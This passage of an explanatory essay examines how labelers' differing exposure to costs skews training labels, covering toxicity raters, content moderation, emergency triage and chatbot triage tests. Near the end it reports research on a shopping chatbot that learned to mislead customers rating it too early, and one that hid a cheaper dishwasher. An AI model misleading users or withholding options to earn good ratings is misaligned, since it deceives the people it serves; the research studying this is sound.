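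Although the average differences are small, the groups disagreed sharply on some comments, in both directions. On more than 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of an identity group and the control group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Four of the five control raters and none of the LGBTQ raters called a comment toxic when its writer said, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, gave that label to a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behavior. With only five raters in each group, some of these splits must be due to chance, but 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those with no gap.

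Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did best and the one trained on African American ratings did worst. On ordinary news comments, the order reversed. Other annotators supplied the correct answers for both tests, so the scores don't show which classifier would serve either community better.

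In newer research, outsiders often see more harm in posts than the targeted group does. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 raters to judge 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic.

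Panels this small would often disagree even if the two populations held identical views. If 70% of each group would call a post toxic, two three-person panels would reach opposite majority verdicts about 34% of the time. So the 27.5% figure doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence that group membership matters.

Outsiders may give higher ratings because they know less about the community. Someone who doesn't know how a community uses a word may mistake friendly teasing for abuse. Suvarna and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding AI-generated comments before and after the posts. If outsiders mainly lacked the surrounding conversation, the comments should have reduced their disagreement with community members. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups. Cultural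 knowledge could still explain much of the gap, because generated comments can't replace years of experience in a community.

Exposure to an error's costs could produce the same pattern, because members of a targeted group are often authors too. The commenter worried about gay relatives would lose that comment if a platform removed it as toxic, and others who write about their own lives could lose theirs. An outsider would lose nothing from these removals. Members of the group are harmed more both when toxic comments stay up and when harmless ones are removed, so their exposure could push their ratings either way.

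Group membership is also a crude measure of knowledge or exposure. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides disagreement among the insiders. A platform cannot learn what gay people in general think of a word by recruiting three gay raters.

The flagging experiments are the clearest evidence that exposure has an effect, because they changed the target while keeping the wording almost the same. The toxicity studies compare people who differ in knowledge and beliefs as well as exposure.

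### Asking about facts or violations

The question put to raters can move their threshold even when nobody has a personal stake. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as obscene language in a comment. For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people label each one under each of two conditions:

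- In the factual condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant found any of them.
- In the rule condition, participants saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

The factual method produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Telling participants in the factual condition what the judgment was for did not close the gap. With comments, the share of items that people labeled significantly differently rose from about 4% to 10% as a result.

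Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave people the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could hurt someone, while a wrong answer about a fact only misdescribes the world. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a comment counts as obscene. If the rater considers a wrongful accusation and a missed violation equally bad, the threshold formula gives 50%, and the rater labels the comment obscene. If the accusation seems twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%, and the rater does not label it obscene.

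Part of the gap could arise because the factual method gives a participant three chances to create a violation. If people wrongly reported each feature 5% of the time, independently of the others, they would create a violation in 14% of harmless items. But when the researchers compared the features one by one, participants reported 11 of the 12 more often in the factual condition, so the three chances are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

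Models trained on factual labels also found too many violations when tested against people's direct judgments of the rules. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model from factual to rule labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

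That comparison assumes the direct judgments are correct. The rule question prompts raters to think about the person accused but doesn't mention anyone the comment might have hurt. If raters were lenient because they overlooked the person hurt, the harsher factual labels could be closer to what everyone affected would want. The experiment shows that the choice of question changes the threshold, but it doesn't show which threshold is better.

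Raters also sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) analyzes 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by 123 people. Raters were asked to label the safety of the chatbot's final response, but they labeled the whole conversation, so a good reply to a hateful user could be labeled unsafe because of the user's words. This error also skews labels in one direction, but it is unrelated to who bears the cost.

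### Permissive raters may be careless

Raters who approve too many harmful posts may be careless rather than indifferent to the harm. As described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues filtered inconsistent annotators out of a dataset of harm ratings for chatbot prompts, which flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The annotators they removed were the more permissive ones. More inconsistent raters judged the prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm ratings.

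The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50 out of 100. Keeping only the consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent ones changed it on 11. So a platform could reverse many of its labels by choosing either half of its raters.

The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as violence, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Even a careful rater could score as inconsistent by finding some violent prompts harmless and others dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that age, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency.

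A moderation company that sees its raters approving too much might ask them to think about the targets, even though some raters instead need clearer definitions or a slower pace. The researchers did not test whether filtering raters would improve a trained reward model.

### Clicks, preferences and "bad for the world"

Platforms rank the posts they don't remove, mostly by predicting which ones readers will click on, reply to or spend time viewing. These signals measure the reader's attention, but not a post's effect on the people it attacks. They can also be wrong about what the reader wants to see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. The data fit this explanation, but confirming it would take an experiment.

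Asking readers what they want removes some of these problems. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

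The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Overall, participants valued the engagement-based tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they valued the engagement-based ones less, by 0.18.

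Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed. It also contained less political hostility, but nearly all of the reduction was in hostility toward the reader's own side.

We would expect this from readers who notice an insult mainly when it is aimed at them. Asking for their considered opinion takes better account of their own interests, but it doesn't lead them to represent their opponents' interests. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those without political hostility, the resulting feed contained much less hostility. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with thousands to choose from might get different results.

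Facebook tried asking users about effects on everyone. In 2020, it surveyed them on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reconstructed what followed from internal documents and interviews:

1. The survey showed that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people.
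2. Facebook's engineers and data scientists trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and the news feed showed those posts less prominently.
3. In early tests, objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely monitored this measure, which the company calls sessions.
4. The team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts, each less strongly. More objectionable posts remained in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall.
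5. Facebook approved the second version.

An internal summary of the first test called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes a news feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. The reporters don't give the size of the fall in sessions, so it is hard to say how much use the company was unwilling to lose.

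Users in this test reported harm to other people when the survey asked about it, and the model learned to predict their answers. Executives weakened the intervention because it hurt the company. Better labels would not have changed that, because executives chose how strongly to act on them.

### Liability for one kind of error

The law can instead push a platform to remove too much. Suppose a country makes platforms legally responsible for unlawful posts they leave up after a complaint, but lets them remove lawful posts without penalty. Using the costs from the start of this section, a platform might bear all 4 units of harm from a missed violation through fines and damages, but only a twentieth of the author's 1-unit loss, through lost visits. It would then remove any post with more than about a 1.2% chance of being a violation, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 4), when the right threshold is 20%.

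Researchers have sent companies flawed complaints to test whether they remove more than the law requires. In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text by the writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. Nas then complained to each provider in the name of a made-up copyright society, and seven of the ten took the text down. European law at the time protected providers from liability only if they acted quickly once they knew about unlawful material. In 2011, Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven online companies in India, which had recently adopted similar rules. Six of the companies removed more than the law required.

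These tests are small and old, and neither included companies that would have been penalized for a wrongful removal. Some staff may have deleted pages because it was easier than investigating. A larger example came in 2018, when the US Congress made websites liable for some content that promotes prostitution. Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ordinary dating ads, and gave the risk of liability as its reason.

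Removals made out of legal caution can later become training data. A classifier trained on the Dutch providers' decisions would label the Multatuli text a violation, even though nobody had judged it unlawful on the merits. The author could correct the label by appealing, but only if they find out about the removal and think an appeal is worth the trouble.

### Meta's enforcement change

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content. It had been taking down millions of posts a day in December 2024, and The BayNet's *Meta Ends Fact-Checking Restrictions* reports that up to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta kept its automated systems focused on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It would rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

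Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the prevalence of violating content, Meta's estimate of how often people view it, stayed largely unchanged in most areas. According to Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. That is only about one more view in every 10,000, but it is a relative increase of roughly 15%, and the additional harassment may be aimed at a small number of people.

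A platform can halve its mistaken removals without judging posts any better, by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes a million posts and 20% of the removals are wrong. If it removed a random half of those posts instead, it would make 100,000 fewer mistakes but leave up 400,000 more posts that broke the rules, or four for each mistake avoided. Dropping its least certain removals would leave up fewer than four, because a larger share of those removals are mistakes. The fall in Meta's mistakes doesn't show how good the trade was unless we also know how many correct removals Meta gave up.

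Meta changed its rules along with its enforcement, which makes the figures harder to compare. The digital rights organization SMEX argues that the reported stability probably doesn't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, because the January changes affected how the company assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. If a post no longer counts as a violation, removing it counts as a mistake and leaving it up doesn't add to the reported prevalence of violations, even though the person it attacks is no better off.

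Relying on reports also changes who supplies the labels. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who worked on online harassment, told Fortune (2025) that this worried him more than the end of Meta's fact-checking program. Reports can come only from people who see a post, and most people don't report what they see. Enock and colleagues cite a survey by the British regulator Ofcom in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Even the participants in their experiments, whose only task was to look for comments to flag, did not flag about half of the abuse. A cruel post that circulates among people who agree with it may never be reported, and a classifier trained on reports would count it as harmless.

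## Emergency triage labels

When patients arrive at a hospital emergency department, a triage nurse has a few minutes and little information to decide who can safely wait. The nurse assigns each patient an urgency level, which sets their place in the queue. The intervention here is giving a patient priority. A false alarm is overtriage, which assigns more urgency than the patient's condition warrants, and a missed harm is undertriage, which assigns less.

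### From the nurse's decision to a training label

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need immediate lifesaving treatment, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
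2. Is the patient likely to get worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many types of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? Patients who need several are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5.
4. Are the patient's heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level dangerous? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

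The hospital's records then contain the patient's age, symptoms and vital signs alongside the level the nurse chose. A developer can train a model to predict the level from the other information, then use the model to suggest levels for new patients. The model learns the thresholds nurses use to separate levels, whatever their reasons for them.

Some of those reasons come from the costs nurses feel. Overtriage takes up a bed and makes other patients wait longer, and the nurse hears about it from colleagues who are short of beds. Undertriage delays a sick patient's care. The nurse doesn't suffer from the delay but may get the blame if the patient collapses in the waiting room. If the delay causes less visible harm, such as a slower recovery, perhaps nobody will connect it with triage.

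Suppose giving priority to someone who doesn't need it does 1 unit of harm in total, through crowding, and making an emergency patient wait does 24. The right threshold for giving priority is then a 4% chance of an emergency. A nurse who feels all the harm from crowding but only a quarter of the patient's harm would give priority only at about 14%. A nurse who dreads blame enough to feel all 24 units, but feels only a quarter of the harm from crowding, would give priority at about 1%. Nurses' labels could therefore be biased in either direction, and finding out which requires data.

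### Crowded departments

The handbook says crowding can lead nurses to assign levels that are too low. It warns that nurses have tended to base the level on the number of free beds rather than on the patient's condition, and the fifth version of the ESI drops two questions partly to discourage this. The handbook also says colleagues press nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full or short of staff, which it calls "dangerous but not uncommon".

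Records from one US hospital show the opposite pattern. *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* analyzes 65,065 visits in 2012. Each additional patient in the department raised the odds that a new arrival would get level 1 or 2 by about 1.1%. A white woman aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain was about 50% more likely to get one of those levels when the department had 75 patients than when it had 25. Doctors also admitted more patients to the hospital when the department was crowded. The researchers suggest that overloaded staff choose whatever seems safest for the patient in front of them.

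Another explanation is that the patients differed. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race and main complaint, but not for vital signs. It also excluded people who walked out. If people with minor problems are more likely to leave when the wait is long, those who remain on busy days will be sicker on average, even if nurses judge everyone the same way.

The Korean study *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* found no association between visits per hour and triage accuracy. The triage threshold could still change with the number of visits, because accuracy can stay the same while overtriage replaces undertriage.

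Crowding also changes the cost of an error. Undertriage is more dangerous when the wait is six hours than when it is 20 minutes, so a nurse who thought only of the patient might choose a more urgent level on a busy day. Nurses using the ESI are not supposed to do this, because the level should describe the patient and not the department. None of these studies varied how much a nurse stood to lose from a mistake, so they can't separate concern for the patient from fear of blame.

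### Mistriage in five million visits

To measure how often nurses choose the wrong level, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the nurse. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) used the care that patients later received as that standard in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments run by the health care company Kaiser Permanente in northern California.

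| Level assigned | Counts as undertriage if the patient later had | Counts as overtriage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two types of resources and no critical treatment |
| 2 | Lifesaving treatment or intensive care within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two types of resources |
| 3 | Critical treatment at any time during the visit | Fewer than two types of resources |
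| 4 | More than one type of resource, a listed treatment or a hospital stay | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, a listed treatment or a hospital stay | Not possible |

By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%, nearly nine times as many. In a later study of children at the same hospitals, reported by MDedge, the undertriage rate was 7.4% and the overtriage rate was 58.5%.

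The low rate of undertriage partly reflects how few patients are critically ill. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of adults who needed critical treatment. The rest included patients with strokes or septic shock. Nurses also gave level 1 or 2 to 16.6% of patients who turned out not to need critical treatment.

Those two rates allow a rough estimate of how nurses weigh the two errors. The published figures imply that about 3% of patients were critically ill. If nurses' impressions of patients follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the nurses acted as if missing a critically ill patient were about 20 times as bad as giving high priority to someone who wasn't critically ill. This estimate treats thousands of decisions by different nurses as if one person had made them. It also counts every level 2 patient who didn't need critical treatment as a false alarm, though level 2 is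 meant to include people who are only at risk. Still, it shows that frequent overtriage can be reasonable when emergencies are rare and misses are serious. Sax and colleagues say more research is needed to find the best balance between the two errors.

Nurses made both kinds of error more often with some groups of patients. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be undertriaged and 4.6% more likely to be overtriaged. Men, younger adults and people from poorer neighborhoods also had higher rates of both. If the only difference were that nurses gave less weight to harm to Black patients, those patients should have been undertriaged more often and overtriaged less often. The higher rates of both errors suggest that nurses were worse at telling which Black patients were seriously ill, though they may also have given less weight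 to harm to them.

The errors for patients taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs fit a threshold shift better. These patients were 30% more likely to be undertriaged and 10% less likely to be overtriaged. But the nurses had no obvious reason to care less about them. Many undertriaged patients needed concentrated sugar through a vein, and more than half of those were taking such drugs, so nurses may have underestimated the danger of low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues propose flagging the medication in the record, which would help only if the errors come from ignorance rather than indifference.

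Hospitals' undertriage rates also differed threefold, and their overtriage rates differed 2.5-fold. A model trained on one hospital's levels could therefore be much more cautious than a model trained on another's. These results apply to version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023.

### Training on later outcomes

A developer can instead train a model to predict what happens to patients, such as whether they need intensive care. The model estimates each patient's risk, and the hospital decides how high the risk must be for a patient to get priority. The nurse's feelings about crowding or blame no longer affect the label directly.

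Outcome models could be most useful in the middle of the scale. ACEP Now reports that 50% to 70% of emergency patients get level 3, and that nurses assign levels 3, 4 and 5 mostly by expected resource use rather than the risk of a bad outcome. A model that perfectly predicted the nurses' levels would still not show which level 3 patients should go first. Sax and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an electronic system separated these patients better than the ESI did and identified more of the people who needed a hospital stay. In another study they cite, models accurately predicted hospital and intensive care admissions but had not yet been tested in real-time use.

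These studies compare outcome-trained models with nurses, not with models trained on nurses' decisions. A model trained on thousands of those decisions might outperform an individual nurse because random errors average out, even though shared habits don't. To compare the two kinds of labels directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on the triage levels nurses assigned and on patient outcomes, use each model for randomly chosen patients, and count delays and deaths among everyone in the waiting room.

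Recent evaluations often use other clinicians as the standard instead. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* treated physicians' triage levels as correct for about 1,500 children. Nurses matched the physicians' levels 53.1% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. ChatGPT 4o's higher agreement doesn't show that following its advice would have harmed fewer children, because physicians also have their own view of how bad each error is.

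Outcome labels have a different weakness because triage affects the outcome. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and quick treatment then prevents a stay in intensive care, the record makes that patient look low-risk. A model trained on many such records could learn that similar patients can wait. A patient rated as less urgent may get fewer tests, and so appear to have needed fewer. Sax and colleagues' measure has this problem too, because it records the care patients received and not whether they recovered.

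### When spending stands in for need

A well-known example of a misleading outcome label involves no rater. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost because they assumed that sicker patients cost more.

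The software predicted spending well, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A label based on spending records the payer's costs. If a patient with severe diabetes can't get to a clinic, the insurer has no bill to pay that month, and the label makes the patient look healthy. Any harm to the patient from the missed visit doesn't appear in the label until it leads to treatment. The payer's records may be accurate, so checking them for errors wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers would have to compare the scores with a separate measure of health.

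The same problem could affect triage research that counts tests and drugs. If two patients are equally ill but doctors order fewer tests for one, that patient is more likely to look overtriaged. This could account for some of the extra overtriage that Sax and colleagues found among Black patients, though their data can't confirm it.

### Doctors who test both too much and too little

Doctors' decisions about testing for heart attacks help separate how heavily they weigh errors from how well they judge risk. A needless test costs money and exposes the patient to some risk, while a missed heart attack can kill. Doctors also have a strong personal reason to avoid misses, because missed heart attacks are still a top malpractice claim, as Obermeyer and Mullainathan note in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. We would expect doctors who fear a lawsuit to order too many tests and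 miss few heart attacks.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict each emergency patient's risk and looked for decisions that didn't match it. A mismatch doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong, because the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the record, such as how ill the patient looked. The researchers used later events to find out:

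1. For patients who had a test, they checked whether it led to treatment that could help. Patients with a low predicted risk rarely benefited.
2. For patients who went home without a test, there was no result to check, so the researchers looked for heart problems and deaths in the following weeks. The doctor who sent a patient home would often never learn of these events.
3. The doctors on some shifts tested more than those on others, and patients don't choose their shift. The researchers compared similar patients who arrived on different shifts to see whether more testing improved their health.

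Doctors tested many predictably low-risk patients who didn't benefit. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, and some of them later had serious heart problems or died. The comparison between shifts confirmed both findings.

Incentives alone can't easily explain this combination. Doctors who rank patients correctly by risk will test too far down the list if they fear lawsuits, and stop too early if they worry mainly about the cost of tests. But they won't skip patients at the top of the list while testing those near the bottom. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. They could then overlook a high-risk patient whose main symptom is something else.

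If a hospital made tests more expensive for doctors to order, doctors would probably cut some useful tests along with the useless ones. Penalizing them more for missed heart attacks would lead them to order more of both. Neither change would teach them which patients were at risk. A model trained to predict doctors' testing decisions would learn their mistaken ranking of patients by risk, and changing its threshold for testing wouldn't correct that ranking.

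### Radiologists' skill and their fear of missing pneumonia

Even when people's decisions differ in only one direction, the cause may be skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system. Some diagnose it much more often than others, even though they see similar patients. The more obvious explanation is that those who diagnose more are more afraid of missing a case, but they may also differ in skill.

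If that were the whole explanation, radiologists who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Chan and colleagues checked this by looking for patients who left without a diagnosis and soon returned with pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, which suggests that these radiologists were worse at reading the X-rays.

Radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a needless diagnosis, so those with less skill diagnose more patients as a precaution, according to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in their decisions.

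Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. One has a sensitivity of 3 and the other a sensitivity of 1, and each uses the best criterion for their skill.

| | Sensitivity of 3 | Sensitivity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 16% | 38% |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 6% | 27% |

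The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more than twice as many patients and still misses over four times as many cases. An observer who knew only the diagnosis rates and assumed that both radiologists had a sensitivity of 3 would conclude that the less skilled one considered a miss nearly 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Inverse decision theory, which uses people's choices to infer how bad they consider each kind of error, can therefore be very wrong if it ignores skill.

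The distinction also affects what a developer should do with the labels. If the second radiologist really considered a miss 200 times as bad, the company could correct the labels by raising the threshold. Here that would make things worse, because the radiologist's current threshold is already the best one for someone who reads X-rays that poorly. Training the radiologist or getting a second opinion would help more. Chan and colleagues likewise find that improving skill works better than telling every radiologist to follow the same guideline.

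Triage nurses may show part of this pattern. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which less experienced nurses tended to overtriage, as we would expect if they were less sure of their judgment. But more experienced nurses tended to undertriage, which greater skill can't explain. They may have become overconfident, or learned how much trouble an unnecessary bed request causes.

### Chatbots that give triage advice

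Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most widely covered test of this use, which examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

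ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies and overtriaged 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. Errors at either end of the scale can go in only one direction, so these figures don't show whether it generally leans towards caution or reassurance. Borderline cases, where two neighboring levels were both acceptable, are more informative. In these, it chose the less urgent level 60.8% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained too few extreme cases, but they didn't test this.

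The emergency figure comes from only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health undertriaged none of the 128 versions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four original emergency cases to six other models and changed how the question was worded and how the models had to answer.

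| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

All the free-text errors on the rewritten cases were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies typically told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a symptom or test result got worse. A physician who reviewed some of the answers considered this advice safe and disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency. Because each format produced new answers, the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. It does show that a high rate of undertriage can depend heavily on the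 test.

Newer tests find errors in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems:

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Overtriage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

Grok had the highest rates of both undertriage and overtriage, as we would expect from a less capable model. If the chatbots differed only in their thresholds, those that undertriaged more would have overtriaged less. However, the differences in overtriage are small enough to be due to chance.

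Chatbots also often give advice too early. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed information in stages. When the right response was to ask for more details, models that had been told to be brief, safe and action-oriented did so only 33.5% of the time. They often recommended seeing a professional instead. The models' stated confidence is little help in finding mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models undertriaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, but they also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their rated answers.

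None of these tests links the errors to which costs raters bore, and a commentator quoted by Medical Brief points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained ChatGPT Health. Doctors and patients, the likely raters, would also have different biases. A doctor paid by a company to judge replies bears neither the cost of a needless hospital trip nor the harm from a delay. A patient bears both, but faces the prospect of the trip while reading the reply and may not learn about the harm until long after rating it. Patients' ratings could therefore favor reassuring replies. A developer could check this by comparing a model's triage advice before and after training on those ratings, using cases in which the patient's outcome is known.

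## Ways to bring the missing costs into training

A patient who rates triage advice straight away doesn't yet know how it will turn out. The bottling operator could know about the customer's injury and still have little reason to act on it, so a fix that works for the patient may not help the customer. Developers can show raters the outcome, ask different people for ratings, give raters a stake in the outcome, collect judgments of harm separately, or add the missing cost to the reward themselves.

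### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot learned to mislead customers who rated it too early, also tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would expose people to real losses, so the researchers simulate them:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products, then buys one of them or leaves.
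2. A language model acting as a "world model" works out the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer needed.
3. The customer learns the result and only then judges the service. To produce training data, the customer compares two shops' chatbots and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

Simulation works only if the chatbot can't influence the simulated result. A false claim about 8K resolution can raise the customer's hopes, but it doesn't change the television. Even an inaccurate world model can help, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

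The researchers measured how well each customer really did on the scale mentioned earlier, where no purchase scores 0 and an unsuitable one scores −1. For a suitable purchase,

utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

A chatbot based on Llama 2 7B left customers with an average utility of −0.71 after reinforcement learning on immediate ratings. The average was 0.18 when the ratings were instead given in hindsight, after a model ten times as large had simulated the outcomes. It was 0.12 when Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself.

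Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
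|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Comparing these chatbots by immediate ratings, as in an ordinary A/B test, would have shown almost no difference between them. But the purchases were imaginary, so the participants lost nothing when one went wrong.

The chatbot can still exploit whatever the customer doesn't find out. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the racks were adjustable, and the customer never learned that the other dishwasher was $180 cheaper.

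Showing more of the future reduces this problem. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps after the conversation, later events can change the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the rewards in this sum are the user's own. All the costs in the experiments fell on the customer too, so they don't show whether hindsight helps when somebody else gets hurt. A video of the injured customer might make the bottling operator care more, or it might not.

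Hindsight can even make the labels worse when harm is uncertain. Suppose the plant opens 100 bottles that each looked 20% likely to be cracked and shows the operator the results. The operator correctly marks 80 stops as needless and 20 as justified. A reward model fitted to those marks would score stopping about 1.4 points below running, although stopping is 3 points better under full costs. The marks are all correct, but they count equally, as users' ratings of refusals do. The company could count each justified stop 19 times, to match the cost of an escaped crack. It could also use the results only to estimate the chance of a crack and then set the threshold for stopping itself, as a hospital can with outcome labels.

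### Asking the people who bear the harm

If the operator doesn't feel the customer's harm, the company could ask customers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to choose whose judgments count without collecting new labels each time. They tested it on ratings of toxic comments:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. It combines a language model with methods that streaming services use to predict which films a person will like.
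2. The developer allocates 12 jury seats, for example six to women and six to men, or three to Black annotators.
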